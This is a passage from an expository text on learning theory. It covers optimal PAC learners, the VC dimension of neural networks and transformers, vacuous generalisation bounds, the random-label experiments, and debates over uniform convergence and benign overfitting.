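The logarithm now depends on a instead of n, and averaging over a leaves only a constant factor. The probability that two of the classifiers err on the same new example is the mean of p(x)², which equals the integral of 2a·P(G) over a from 0 to 1 and is therefore at most 320(2d + 1)/m. Repeating the argument for higher moments shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, the error is at most 10^7 (d + log(1/δ))/n. In the running example, the constant makes this bound vacuous below 140 million examples. Earlier work on the same learner had proved a bound of the optimal order on average, but its high-probability bound had an extra log log factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy used a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to shorten their original proof.

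Simpler voting schemes came last. Hans Simon's 2015 algorithm, a majority vote of classifiers trained on separate data sets, reduced the logarithm to a very slowly growing function. Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) removed it completely. Hanneke's algorithm takes a majority vote of classifiers trained on overlapping subsamples, which it builds recursively. At each stage it sets aside three parts of the data and makes three recursive calls on the rest, each of which permanently adds a different pair of the parts to its training data. So each part is left out of the training data for a third of the classifiers, and the others fit it. If classifiers in that third err often, the part contains many examples of their errors, so the other classifiers have learned to avoid those errors. For 10,000 examples, the algorithm needs about 1,500 subsamples.

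*Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) showed that a much older method does just as well. Bagging, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, draws random samples with replacement from the training data, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. In the running example 233 samples are enough, and each can be as small as 2% of the data. Larsen also cites classes, like the one above with exactly ten −1 labels, for which the logarithm is unavoidable for every learner restricted to H. Avoiding it on these classes requires a learner that can return a classifier outside H, as a majority vote can be.

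*The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) obtains the optimal expected error by measuring information. Each training example is paired with a ghost example, and a coin toss decides which of the two the learner sees. The measure is the number of bits that the learner's mistakes on all 2n examples reveal about the coin tosses. For ERM, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits this number to about d log n. A randomised majority of five classifiers reduces it to order d, which implies an expected error of order d/n.

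### Learners that are optimal at every error rate

Between L* = 0 and L* near one half, the lower bound on excess error is of order

sqrt( L*(d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The square-root term comes from the biased-coin construction, which puts total probability 2L* on the shattered points, labels them by nearly fair coins, and puts the remaining probability on one point whose label is certain. Only about 2L* n examples are informative. The excess error on the shattered points is 0.17 sqrt(d/(2L* n)), and multiplying it by their probability, 2L*, gives 0.24 sqrt(L* d/n).

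ERM falls short of this bound by a factor of sqrt(log(1/L*)) in the main part of the square-root term and log(n/d) in the additive term. In 2024 Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy found a learner with the right square-root term but an extra factor of log⁵(n/d) in the additive term. In August 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues removed that factor. The table shows the three upper bounds in the running example for L* = 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

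| Learner | Square-root term | Additive term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.0073 | 0.0078 |
| Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy | 0.0037 | 20 |
| Mathiasen and colleagues | 0.0037 | 0.0014 |

The 2024 bound is useful only for very large samples, because log⁵(n/d) is about 15,000 here. The new learner matches the lower bound up to a constant at every L*, and it does not need to know L* or δ.

Its proof starts with a game in which the learner sees n inputs and all but one of their labels, and predicts the missing label. The 2^n possible label sequences are the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in a single label. Hiding a label leaves two candidates, the ends of an edge, so a prediction rule chooses one end of every edge. If we hide each label in turn, the number of mistakes is the number of edges at the true corner for which the rule chose the other end.

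To find a good rule, Mathiasen and colleagues toss a coin for each example to decide whether it goes into a set T, run ERM on T, and use the result to predict labels outside T. For each example, let w be the probability that this prediction is wrong, given that the example is not in T. In that case T doesn't contain the hidden label, so ERM makes the same prediction at both ends of the edge. The two values of w therefore add up to 1 and describe a fractional choice between the ends.

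Rademacher complexity enters when we add up w over any set D of examples. Let ρ be the smallest number of mistakes that a classifier in H makes on all n examples. On T, ERM does at least as well as that classifier, so its mistakes there number at most ρ/2 on average. The number of mistakes in D outside T minus the number inside T is a sum with random signs, +1 for each example outside T and −1 for each one inside. This is symmetrisation, with T as the training sample and the other examples as the ghost sample. The sum of w over D is therefore at most

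ρ + E max over h of Σ σ_i h(x_i) ≤ ρ + 60 sqrt(d|D|),

where the sum runs over the examples in D and the last step is the chaining bound with its textbook constant.

If D contained all n examples, this would give only the familiar sqrt(d/n). The improvement comes from using smaller sets. Hall's theorem, a classical result about matching, turns the fractional choices into definite ones if no group of corners has too many edges inside it. For each corner, D needs to include only the directions that lead to other corners in the group. The resulting rule makes at most

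ρ + 120 sqrt(dρ) + 7,202d

mistakes, and dividing by n gives an error bound with the right dependence on the best classifier's error rate.

A rule that is good on average over hidden labels can still fail too often on unlucky samples, so the learner averages the predictions of rules trained on successively longer stretches of the data, which gives each input a score between −1 and +1. A majority vote could double the error, which is harmless only when L* = 0, so the learner instead chooses the cut-off for the score by running ERM on another third of the data. The final classifier is deterministic and generally lies outside H.

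The constant in the theorem is 2·10^8. In the running example with L* = 0.01, the bound on the excess error is about 1.2 million, and it takes at least 3.6 billion examples to bring it below 1. The algorithm also has to fix a choice for every edge of a cube with 2^n corners, so as written it cannot be run on any sample of practical size.

*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) extends the result to classifiers with more than two labels, determining the optimal excess error at every L*. The proofs of its main theorems have been checked in Lean. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) extends the result by replacing the VC dimension with the largest number of randomly drawn inputs that H shatters with positive probability. This number depends on the distribution and can be 1 even when the VC dimension is arbitrarily large. The replacement is possible because the prediction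 game involves only the labellings that H produces on the inputs drawn.

When labels have no noise, a learner can beat ERM in another way, even when L* is large. For classes of finite diameter K, Ben-David and colleagues established a sample size of order K^(1/3)/ε, which comes from combining ERM with memorisation. For example, suppose that K rare inputs have total probability p and that each has a fixed label, chosen by a coin with a small bias b. The class contains two classifiers, one answering +1 on all these inputs and one answering −1. A sample that includes m = pn of the inputs reveals the direction of the bias only if b is at least about 1/√m. A learner that guesses the wrong direction loses about pb, but memorising the labels it has seen reduces its error by about pm/(2K), since the better of the two classifiers is wrong on nearly half of them. With b about 1/√m, the loss outweighs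 the gain only while m is below roughly K^(2/3). When m reaches that size, the excess error is about p/√m = √m/n, or K^(1/3)/n, which gives the cube root.

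## Large neural networks and vacuous bounds

VC bounds are informative only if the sample size n is much larger than the VC dimension d. The complexity term of the standard theorem, sqrt(2d log(en/d)/n), falls below 1 only when n exceeds 5.4d, and below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, only when n exceeds about 37d. For linear classifiers on 10 features, about 400 examples satisfy both conditions. Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and their VC dimension can exceed the number of weights.

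### The VC dimension of a neural network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In a binary classifier, the sign of the last unit's output is the predicted label. Learning adjusts the weights and the constants, and we call both weights.

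Consider networks with W weights in L layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network of this size lies between

c W L log(W/L) and C W L log W,

where c and C are constants. In practice L is far smaller than W, so the two expressions have the same order.

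The proof of the upper bound counts labellings by dividing up the space of weights. It fixes n inputs and treats the weights as variables. By a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren, m polynomials of degree at most D in v variables, with m ≥ v, have at most 2(2emD/v)^v combinations of signs. A single linear unit on 10 features gives n polynomials of degree 1 in 11 variables. In the running example, the lemma gives an upper bound of e^94 labellings, compared with e^86 from the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

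In a deeper network, the inputs to the first-layer units are linear in the weights. Their signs determine which units are active on which examples, so they divide the space of weights into a limited number of regions. Within one region, each first-layer output is either 0 or a fixed linear function of the weights. The inputs to the second layer are then polynomials of degree 2, and their signs divide each region further. At layer i the degree is i, and the polynomials involve the W_i weights in layers 1 to i. If layer i has k_i units, the number of labellings is at most the product over all layers of

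2 (2e n i k_i / W_i)^(W_i).

The exponents W_i add up to at most LW, because a first-layer weight counts again in every later layer. To shatter n inputs, a network must produce all 2^n labellings, which is impossible once n exceeds a constant multiple of LW log W. If the units output only 0 or 1, their outputs are constant within a region, so each weight counts once and the VC dimension has order W log W at any depth.

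The proof of the lower bound resembles the sine example, in which one parameter stored a label in each of its binary digits. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues build a ReLU network whose inputs each specify a weight and a digit position. The first layer selects the weight, and later layers extract its digits a few at a time and output the one at the specified position. We can choose the digits freely, so the network can label these inputs in every possible way. One version with 23 layers and 11,066 weights stores 16 digits in each of 10,000 weights, so its VC dimension is at least 160,000. A network with L layers can read only about L log(W/L) digits of a number, so depth limits this method, unlike the sine example.

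In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With one output unit instead of ten, the network would have 1,730,561 weights, about 35 per training image. By the explicit form of the upper bound, its VC dimension is at most 116 million, so it would take about 4.3 billion images to guarantee a gap of at most 0.5. Even if the VC dimension were no larger than the number of weights, it would take 64 million.

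### Transformers and language models

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers let each position collect information from the others. Every position assigns a score to every other, and the exponentials of the scores determine how much each one contributes. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study a simpler version called hard attention, in which each position attends only to the one with the highest score. They prove that the VC dimension is at most of order

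W L log(TW),

and that some transformers come close to this.

The upper bound extends the region-counting proof. If we fix the order of the scores at every position, the output is again a polynomial in the weights. Comparing scores multiplies the number of polynomials by up to T³, but the bound depends on that number only logarithmically. For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues fill the sequence with all possible patterns of about log₂ T labels, so that a single attention step can retrieve a whole pattern.

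Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that the VC dimension of a fixed architecture with the usual exponential attention grows no faster than T⁴, where T is the number of positions. The exponent is 4 because the network computes an exponential for each of about T² pairs of positions, and the logarithm of the number of regions can grow like the square of the number of exponentials. The largest VC dimension they demonstrate grows only in proportion to T, so the true rate is open.

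For a rough calculation, take a language model with 7 billion weights in 32 layers, trained on 5 trillion tokens with T = 4,096. These figures are in the range of the smaller open models of 2025. To apply the binary theory, suppose the model predicts a yes-or-no property of the next token. The training set has about 700 tokens per weight. But with the constant set to 1, W L log(TW) is 6.9 trillion, which is more than the number of tokens, so the VC bound is above 1.

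Counting the models that a computer can represent gives a smaller bound. If each weight takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^(16W) models, and the union bound from the finite case gives 0.088. This would be informative if the tokens were independent, but tokens from the same document are dependent. If the average document has 1,000 tokens and we treat each document as one example, n falls to 5 billion, fewer than the number of weights, and the bound rises to 2.8.

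### Fitting random labels

The Rademacher bound can still be useful when the VC dimension is large, because the VC dimension describes the worst set of inputs, and the networks might produce far fewer labellings on real images. Experiments that Zhang and colleagues published in 2016 ruled out this possibility for the image classifiers of the time.

They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random class and trained standard networks on the relabelled data without changing the training settings. The table compares these networks with the same networks trained on the true labels. None of the runs used regularisation (measures meant to prevent overfitting, such as penalties on large weights).

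| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Implied complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 1.000 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 0.996 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 1.000 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 0.987 |

After training on random labels, the networks' test accuracy was about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A larger Inception network also fit random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, reaching 95.2% training accuracy. When trained on the true labels, it reached 59.8% test accuracy.

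The last column uses the formula R_n(H) = 1 − 2 × (lowest error rate on random labels). Labeling five of the ten classes +1 and the other five −1 gives a binary problem in which random classes become fair coin tosses. A network that gets the class right also gets the sign right, so its binary error rate on random labels is at most its ten-class error rate. The training algorithm may miss the best weights, so the implied values are lower bounds on the exact values for the labels drawn. With 50,000 images, the exact value for a single draw is within about 0.012 of the average over all draws, with 95% confidence.

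When R_n(H) is near 1, the bound on the true error is about 100% or more, whatever the real labels are. The small Inception network trained on the true labels, however, had a gap of only 14 percentage points between training and test error. Chaining and better constants cannot make the bound useful, because they only improve estimates of R_n(H), which is itself close to its maximum.

Regularisation does not solve the problem. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels on CIFAR-10, though AlexNet did not. On ImageNet, the larger Inception network reached 91.2% training accuracy on random labels with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the training algorithm cannot effectively be searching only a small,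 simple part of the class, because the training error on random labels would then have been high.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs with k features each. To prove this, we project the inputs onto a line so that they land at different points t_1 < t_2 < … < t_n. We choose thresholds b_1 < t_1 < b_2 < t_2 < … < b_n < t_n and let hidden unit j compute max(0, t − b_j). Unit j is then 0 on the first j − 1 points and positive on the rest, so we can choose the output weights one at a time, each correcting the output at the next point without changing the earlier ones. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which have 2,352 features after cropping, 102,352 weights are enough to fit any labels, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

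### Limiting the size of the weights

A class of networks may be rich only because its weights can be arbitrarily large. The margin bound for linear scores depends on the norm of the weight vector instead of the number of features, and a similar argument works for neural networks.

The margin bound rests on a bound for the complexity of linear scores w · x, which has a short proof. Let B be the greatest length of w and X that of the inputs. For fixed signs σ_i, the best w points in the direction of Σ σ_i x_i, so the supremum of (1/n) Σ σ_i (w · x_i) is B/n times the length of that vector. The mean squared length is Σ |x_i|², because σ_i σ_j has mean zero whenever i ≠ j. The mean length is at most the square root of this, so

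R̂_n ≤ BX/√n.

Now consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and the score f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j · x). Multiplying w_j by a positive number multiplies the unit's output by the same number. We can therefore rescale every w_j to length 1 and move its original length into the output weight, which becomes v_j |w_j|. The sum Σ_j |v_j| |w_j| is the path norm of the network. If it is at most K, the correlation of f with the random signs is at most K times that of the best single unit, in absolute value. The contraction inequality reduces the single unit to the linear case with B = 1, and the absolute value costs a factor of 2, so

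R̂_n ≤ 2KX/√n.

In the margin bound, the complexity term becomes 4KX/(γ√n), where γ is the margin. This term does not include the number of hidden units. For n = 50,000 images of length X = 1, it is below 1 only if K is less than about 56γ.

Zhang and colleagues used a linear method, not a neural network, to fit the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set exactly, with the shortest weight vector that does so. Without preprocessing, the weight vector had length 220 and the test error was 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the length rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. If we assume input vectors of length 1 and a margin of 1, the complexity term is 1.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Both values are more than 100 times the measured error, and the better classifier has the larger value.

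Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a margin bound for deep networks. Let s_i be the spectral norm of layer i, which is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Let r_i be the sum of the lengths of the matrix's columns divided by s_i. Without its constants and logarithms, the complexity term as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states it is

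( X / (γ√n) ) · s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_L · ( Σ r_i^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The bound has to include the product of the norms because doubling every weight in one layer of a ReLU network doubles the scores and margins without changing any prediction. A bound that divided by γ without including the norms would shrink even though the classifier was the same.

The product of the s_i covers the worst case, in which every layer stretches the input as much as it can, but typical inputs are stretched far less. In a network with ten layers of 512 units and weights about as large as at random initialisation, r_i is about 256 and the last factor is about 8,100. Neither the scores nor the margin can exceed X times the product of the s_i. Even at this maximum margin, the complexity term for 50,000 images would be about 36, and real margins are much smaller, which makes the term larger.

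Norm-based bounds also exist for transformers. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Trauger and Tewari in which the required sample size does not depend on sequence length but grows exponentially with depth.

### Distance from the starting point

Training starts from random weights and, in very wide networks, usually changes them little. Most of a trained network's path norm may therefore come from the random initial weights, which contain no information about the labels. For example, if a network has m hidden units with |v_j| = 1/√m and |w_j| = 1, its path norm is √m. With m = 262,144, 13,007 training images and X = γ = 1, the complexity term 4KX/(γ√n) is 18 before training.

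*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) replaces |w_j| in the path norm with the distance w_j has moved from its starting value. If the changes in all the hidden weights, taken as a single vector, have length D, the new path norm in this example is at most D whatever the width, and it is D/√m if only one unit moves. The bound also has a term for the outputs of the initial hidden units, because the learner can combine them in many ways by choosing the output weights.

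The rescaling step of the earlier proof fails here because the change in a unit's output is not proportional to the change in its weights. Lei and Xie instead use peeling. They slice the class by how far a unit's weights have moved, then combine the complexities of the slices over all units. The combined class is a union of finitely many classes, so the width enters this part of the bound only through a logarithm. They also prove a lower bound on the complexity of the whole class that matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

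Lei and Xie tested their bound on two binary tasks, distinguishing 1s from 7s in MNIST (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The networks had one hidden layer, with up to 262,144 units for MNIST and 131,072 for CIFAR-10. The largest had about 268 million weights, over 20,000 per image. Lei and Xie computed their bound with all its constants and compared it with earlier ones based on weight counts, norms and distance from initialisation. Only theirs stayed below 1 in every setting. A bound based on the number of weights W and images n has a rough size of sqrt(W/n), which is 144 for the largest network. However, random guessing has an error of 0.5 on these tasks, so a bound below 1 is a low standard, and the networks had only one hidden layer.

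For deep networks, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, use the effect of training directly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the training loss, keeps a sufficiently wide network close to its starting point. They bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks in that neighbourhood. Their main assumption is that a linear classifier could separate the data with margin γ, using as its features the derivatives of the initial network's output with respect to its weights. The expected loss on new data is then of order

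L⁶/(nγ²),

up to logarithms. It falls like 1/n, and the depth enters through a power, whereas an earlier bound with the same dependence on n grew exponentially with depth.

The theorem applies only to extremely wide networks, because each layer must have at least on the order of L¹⁶/γ⁸ units. With five layers, γ = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, this is about 10¹⁹ units per layer, and the bound for 50,000 examples is 31. The bound is useful for its order of growth, but it provides no meaningful guarantee for an actual network.

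*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies Rademacher complexity to the steps a training algorithm can take from a given point. The paper bounds the error in estimating the gradient from a batch of examples, not the error of the trained network.

Another approach replaces the full class with the set of weights that training visits. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reviews this work, beginning with a bound for a fixed set of weights. The bound depends on the set's dimension, defined by how fast the covering number grows as the scale shrinks. If the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the weights, the gap is at most about sqrt(2 dim · log n / n), ignoring δ. With 50,000 images, this is 27 for a set that fills all 1,649,402 dimensions of the small Inception network's weight space, and it would fall below 0.5 if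 the dimension were at most about 580. A path of training steps might have a dimension that low, even in a space of millions of dimensions.

But the visited set depends on the sample, just as the classifier chosen by ERM does, so bounds of this kind include a second term that measures how strong the dependence is. Leroux and colleagues describe this term as intractable for practical training algorithms. The newest work they cover removes it by assuming stability, meaning that replacing a few training examples changes the visited set only slightly.

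## Whether uniform convergence can explain models that fit their training data

The random-label experiments showed that a bound covering every classifier a large network can represent is vacuous. A much stronger claim is that every uniform bound is vacuous, even one that covers only the classifiers that training tends to produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed learning problems where a version of this claim holds. Later work has disputed how much follows from these examples.

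### The smallest class a bound could use

To rule out all uniform bounds at once, Nagarajan and Kolter define the best one possible. Discard some unlucky samples with total probability at most δ, and let 𝒮 be the set of those that remain. Let H_δ contain only the classifiers that the learner returns on samples in 𝒮. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the largest value of

|L(h) − L̂(h)| over all h in H_δ and all samples S in 𝒮,

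with 𝒮 chosen to make this value as small as possible. A smaller class would leave out classifiers that the learner does return, so the bound would no longer apply to them.

Because the definition lets h and S vary separately, a classifier learned from one typical sample must also have a small gap on every other typical sample.

### Flipping the noise

In the main example, each input has a few signal features x_1 and D noise features x_2. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/D per feature, so the squared length of x_2 is close to 32. A linear classifier starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step per example, which gives weights w_1 = 2nu on the signal and w_2 = Σ y_i x_2,i on the noise.

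An input x with score h(x) gets the right label when y h(x) is positive. The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to this product for every input. On training example i, the vector w_2 contains y_i x_2,i, which contributes about 32. The other n − 1 terms contribute a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation of about 32 sqrt(n/D), which is about 1 for n = 10,000 examples and D = 10 million noise features. On a new input, the product is only the signal plus the random amount.

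| Input | y h(x) |
| --- | --- |
| Training example | 36 ± 1 |
| New example | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | −28 ± 1 |

The training error is 0 and the true error is about 0.00004. But suppose we replace x_2 by −x_2 in every training example and keep the labels. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this flipped sample S′ is as likely as S, yet the classifier learned from S mislabels every example in it.

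For any choice of 𝒮, a random sample S lies outside 𝒮 with probability at most δ, and so does its flipped sample S′, because it has the same distribution. The learned classifier h_S has a true error above ε with probability at most δ, and it labels at least one point of S′ correctly with probability at most 2δ/3. For δ ≤ 1/4 these probabilities add up to less than 1, so some S avoids all four events. For that S, h_S belongs to H_δ, S′ belongs to 𝒮, and the error of h_S on S′ exceeds its true error by at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires D to be at least of order n log(n/δ) and n log(1/ε).

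Discarding the bad samples does not help, because each classifier has its own flipped sample, and together these make up nearly all samples.

The margin bound for linear scores fails here too. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is 36. The growth of the weight vector cancels the bound's 1/√n factor, so the complexity term is about 1.9 for every n.

### Experiments with networks

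Nagarajan and Kolter found the same growth in trained networks. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10, then evaluated two norm-based bounds, including the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. In five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer, trained on one example at a time, the weights' distance from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n.

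| Network and batch size | Bounds change like | Test error changes like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five layers, one example per step | n^0.68 | n^−0.43 |
| Five layers, 32 examples per step | n^−0.23 | n^−0.44 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.07 | n^−0.35 |

At the rates in the top row, quadrupling the training set lowers the test error by 45% but multiplies the bounds by 2.6. A bound based on the number of weights is also vacuous, but it falls as n grows. Whether the other bounds grow depends on the training method. With larger batches they fall, though more slowly than the test error.

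A further experiment tested the flipping argument without noise features. The inputs had 1,000 features, and the two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units was trained to separate them using n examples, with n between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell like 1/√n. The researchers then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and reversed its label. The new sample was again as likely as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it because the learned boundary bends around each training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks behave similarly, with a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities near the training data. They leave open whether uniform convergence can work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

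### Two-sided and one-sided gaps

The classifier's error on the flipped sample is far higher than its true error. Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that a gap in this direction is harmless. To prove that a classifier is accurate, we only need to show that classifiers with high true error rarely have low training error, so an upper bound on L(h) − L̂(h) is enough. Such a bound is easy to get in the linear example because we can choose 𝒮 so that every classifier in H_δ has a true error of at most ε, which means its true error exceeds its training error by at most ε.

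Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this restriction, but reply that existing proofs in effect bound the two-sided gap, even when the theorem mentions only one side. Rademacher complexity is an example. Suppose S is a typical sample, the σ_i are random signs, and the noise part of each example i is multiplied by y_i σ_i. The resulting sample is as likely as S, and from it the learner obtains w_2 = Σ σ_i x_2,i. On the original input x_i, this classifier has a score of about 4y_i + 32σ_i, which has the sign of σ_i. So for almost every pattern of random labels, H_δ contains a classifier that fits it perfectly. With δ = 0.05, the Rademacher complexity of H_δ is at least about 0.9, although all its members are nearly perfect classifiers.

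This argument cannot refute a one-sided bound. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) observe in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that whenever a learner is accurate, the accurate classifiers it returns form a class with a small one-sided gap. The difficulty is proving that the gap is small without first proving that the learner is accurate.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result is therefore narrower than some summaries suggest. Their theorems concern two constructed problems, the linear one and an infinitely wide network in which only the output weights change, and their result for the ReLU network rests on an experiment. Yet the survey by Leroux and colleagues says they prove that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. That reason fits the full class of networks, which contains inaccurate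 memorisers, but not the fixed set H_δ in the linear example, which contains none. The survey also defines the gap as one-sided, and the one-sided gap over H_δ is at most ε.

The construction also does not contradict the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which concerns distribution-free guarantees. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain how well a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

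### Bounding a nearby classifier instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a classifier Q that resembles the learned classifier ĥ but depends less on the details of the sample. The expected gap of ĥ is the sum of the expected values of

- L(ĥ) − L(Q), the difference in true error;
- L(Q) − L̂(Q), the gap of the surrogate;
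- L̂(Q) − L̂(ĥ), the extra training error of the surrogate.

Only the surrogate's gap requires a uniform bound. The test case is a simplified version of the flipping construction. Inputs are long strings of random bits, and the label records whether ones or zeros are in the majority. The learned classifier is correct everywhere except on the strings obtained by reversing every bit of a training input. It makes no training errors, and with 200 bits and 10,000 examples its true error is practically zero. Reversing all the bits and labels in the sample gives an equally likely sample on which the classifier is always wrong, so the two-sided uniform bound is again close to 1.

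To build the surrogate, we redraw the first 30 bits of every training input at random and average over the resulting classifiers. A reversed training input then matches a redrawn one with probability about one in a billion. The surrogate depends on the remaining 170 bits per example, so it belongs to a finite class and Massart's lemma applies. The class is very large, but its loss vectors are so short that the bound of Negrea and colleagues on the expected gap is about 0.0002.

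This works because the example makes it easy to see which information to discard. The method gives no way to choose that information for a real network, and it can become circular. If the surrogate ignores the sample, its own gap is zero on average, but its extra training error equals the gap of ĥ, which we were trying to bound.

### Fitting noise without harm

The labels in both examples so far have no noise. Noise makes the problem harder, because a classifier with no training errors must reproduce the wrong labels. If 10% of labels are random errors, the gap between its training and test error is at least 10 percentage points, and no valid bound can be smaller. A useful bound must be close to the noise level, so one that is twice as large is too loose.

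Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data exactly and still predicting almost as well as possible. The best-understood case is linear regression, where the label y is a number equal to w* · x plus noise of variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. No predictor has an expected loss below σ². When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors, called interpolators, fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the shortest one, the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ.

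Zhou and colleagues analyse a simple case with a few signal features of variance 1 and a very large number J of junk features, each with variance λ/J and unrelated to the label. The junk part of each input has squared length close to λ, and the junk parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular. Each training example therefore has its own direction in which ŵ can fit that example's noise. Fitting a noise value e takes a weight of e/√λ in that direction, so the squared length of ŵ is about σ²n/λ. A new input has almost no component along these directions, so the fitted noise has almost no effect on its prediction. The loss of ŵ approaches σ² as n grows, provided that λ grows more slowly than n.

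Ordinary uniform convergence can't prove this. Over all weight vectors no longer than ŵ, the mean two-sided gap between training error and true loss grows without limit. Restricting to the interpolators that the learner returns on typical samples still leaves a gap of at least 3σ², by the same flipping argument. Suppose there are no signal features. The interpolator learned after flipping the signs of the junk features predicts −y_i on the original example i, so its mean squared error on the original sample is 4σ², while its true loss is about σ².

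The surrogate method works here. Negrea and colleagues use the minimum-norm interpolator of the same inputs with noiseless labels as the surrogate, and prove that uniform convergence holds for it. But the surrogate's training error on the noisy labels is about σ², so uniform convergence accounts for only part of the gap between training and test error. They account for the rest by separately calculating how little the fitted label noise affects new predictions.

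### Predictors with zero training error

Zhou and colleagues instead keep the learned predictor and apply the uniform bound only to predictors that fit the training sample exactly (interpolators). The bound for consistent classifiers has the same restriction but assumes noise-free labels. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest true loss among interpolators at most α times as long as the shortest one, ŵ, tends to α²σ². For α = 1 this is the optimal loss, σ², and an interpolator 10% longer than ŵ has a limiting loss of at most 1.21σ².

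The factor α² follows from a short calculation. Any interpolator is ŵ + v, where v is perpendicular to ŵ and changes no prediction on the training set. Suppose v changes the weight of one signal feature by s. Then v must cancel the effect on each training example by using that example's private direction, which takes a squared length of about s²n/λ in total. The squared length of v can be at most (α² − 1)σ²n/λ, so s² is at most (α² − 1)σ². This change adds s² to the true loss, which brings it to at most α²σ².

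Zhou and colleagues suspected that a bound of this kind holds much more widely, with the mean squared length of the inputs in place of λ. An existing general theorem had the right form, but with a factor of 200,000 log³ n, or about 160 million for 10,000 examples. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the sharp version for Gaussian inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator of length at most B has a true loss of at most

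(1 + γ) B²X²/n,

where X² is the mean squared length of an input and γ tends to zero as n grows. Apart from the factor 1 + γ, this is the square of BX/√n, the usual bound on the Rademacher complexity of linear scores. So the quantity that gives a vacuous bound when we add it to the training error gives a sharp one when we square it and consider only interpolators.

Their general theorem replaces the ball of vectors with any compact set and measures the set by its Gaussian width, the mean of the largest absolute inner product between a member of the set and a random Gaussian vector. It gives conditions for benign overfitting slightly more general than earlier ones, which Bartlett, Long and others had derived without a uniform bound on the interpolator itself. Roughly, the inputs must have far fewer than n directions of high variance, and the remaining variance must be small in total compared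 with n but spread over many more than n directions.

These results are for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The constants are also large. If the constant in the general theorem is 66, its proven upper limit, and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only above about 13,000 examples.

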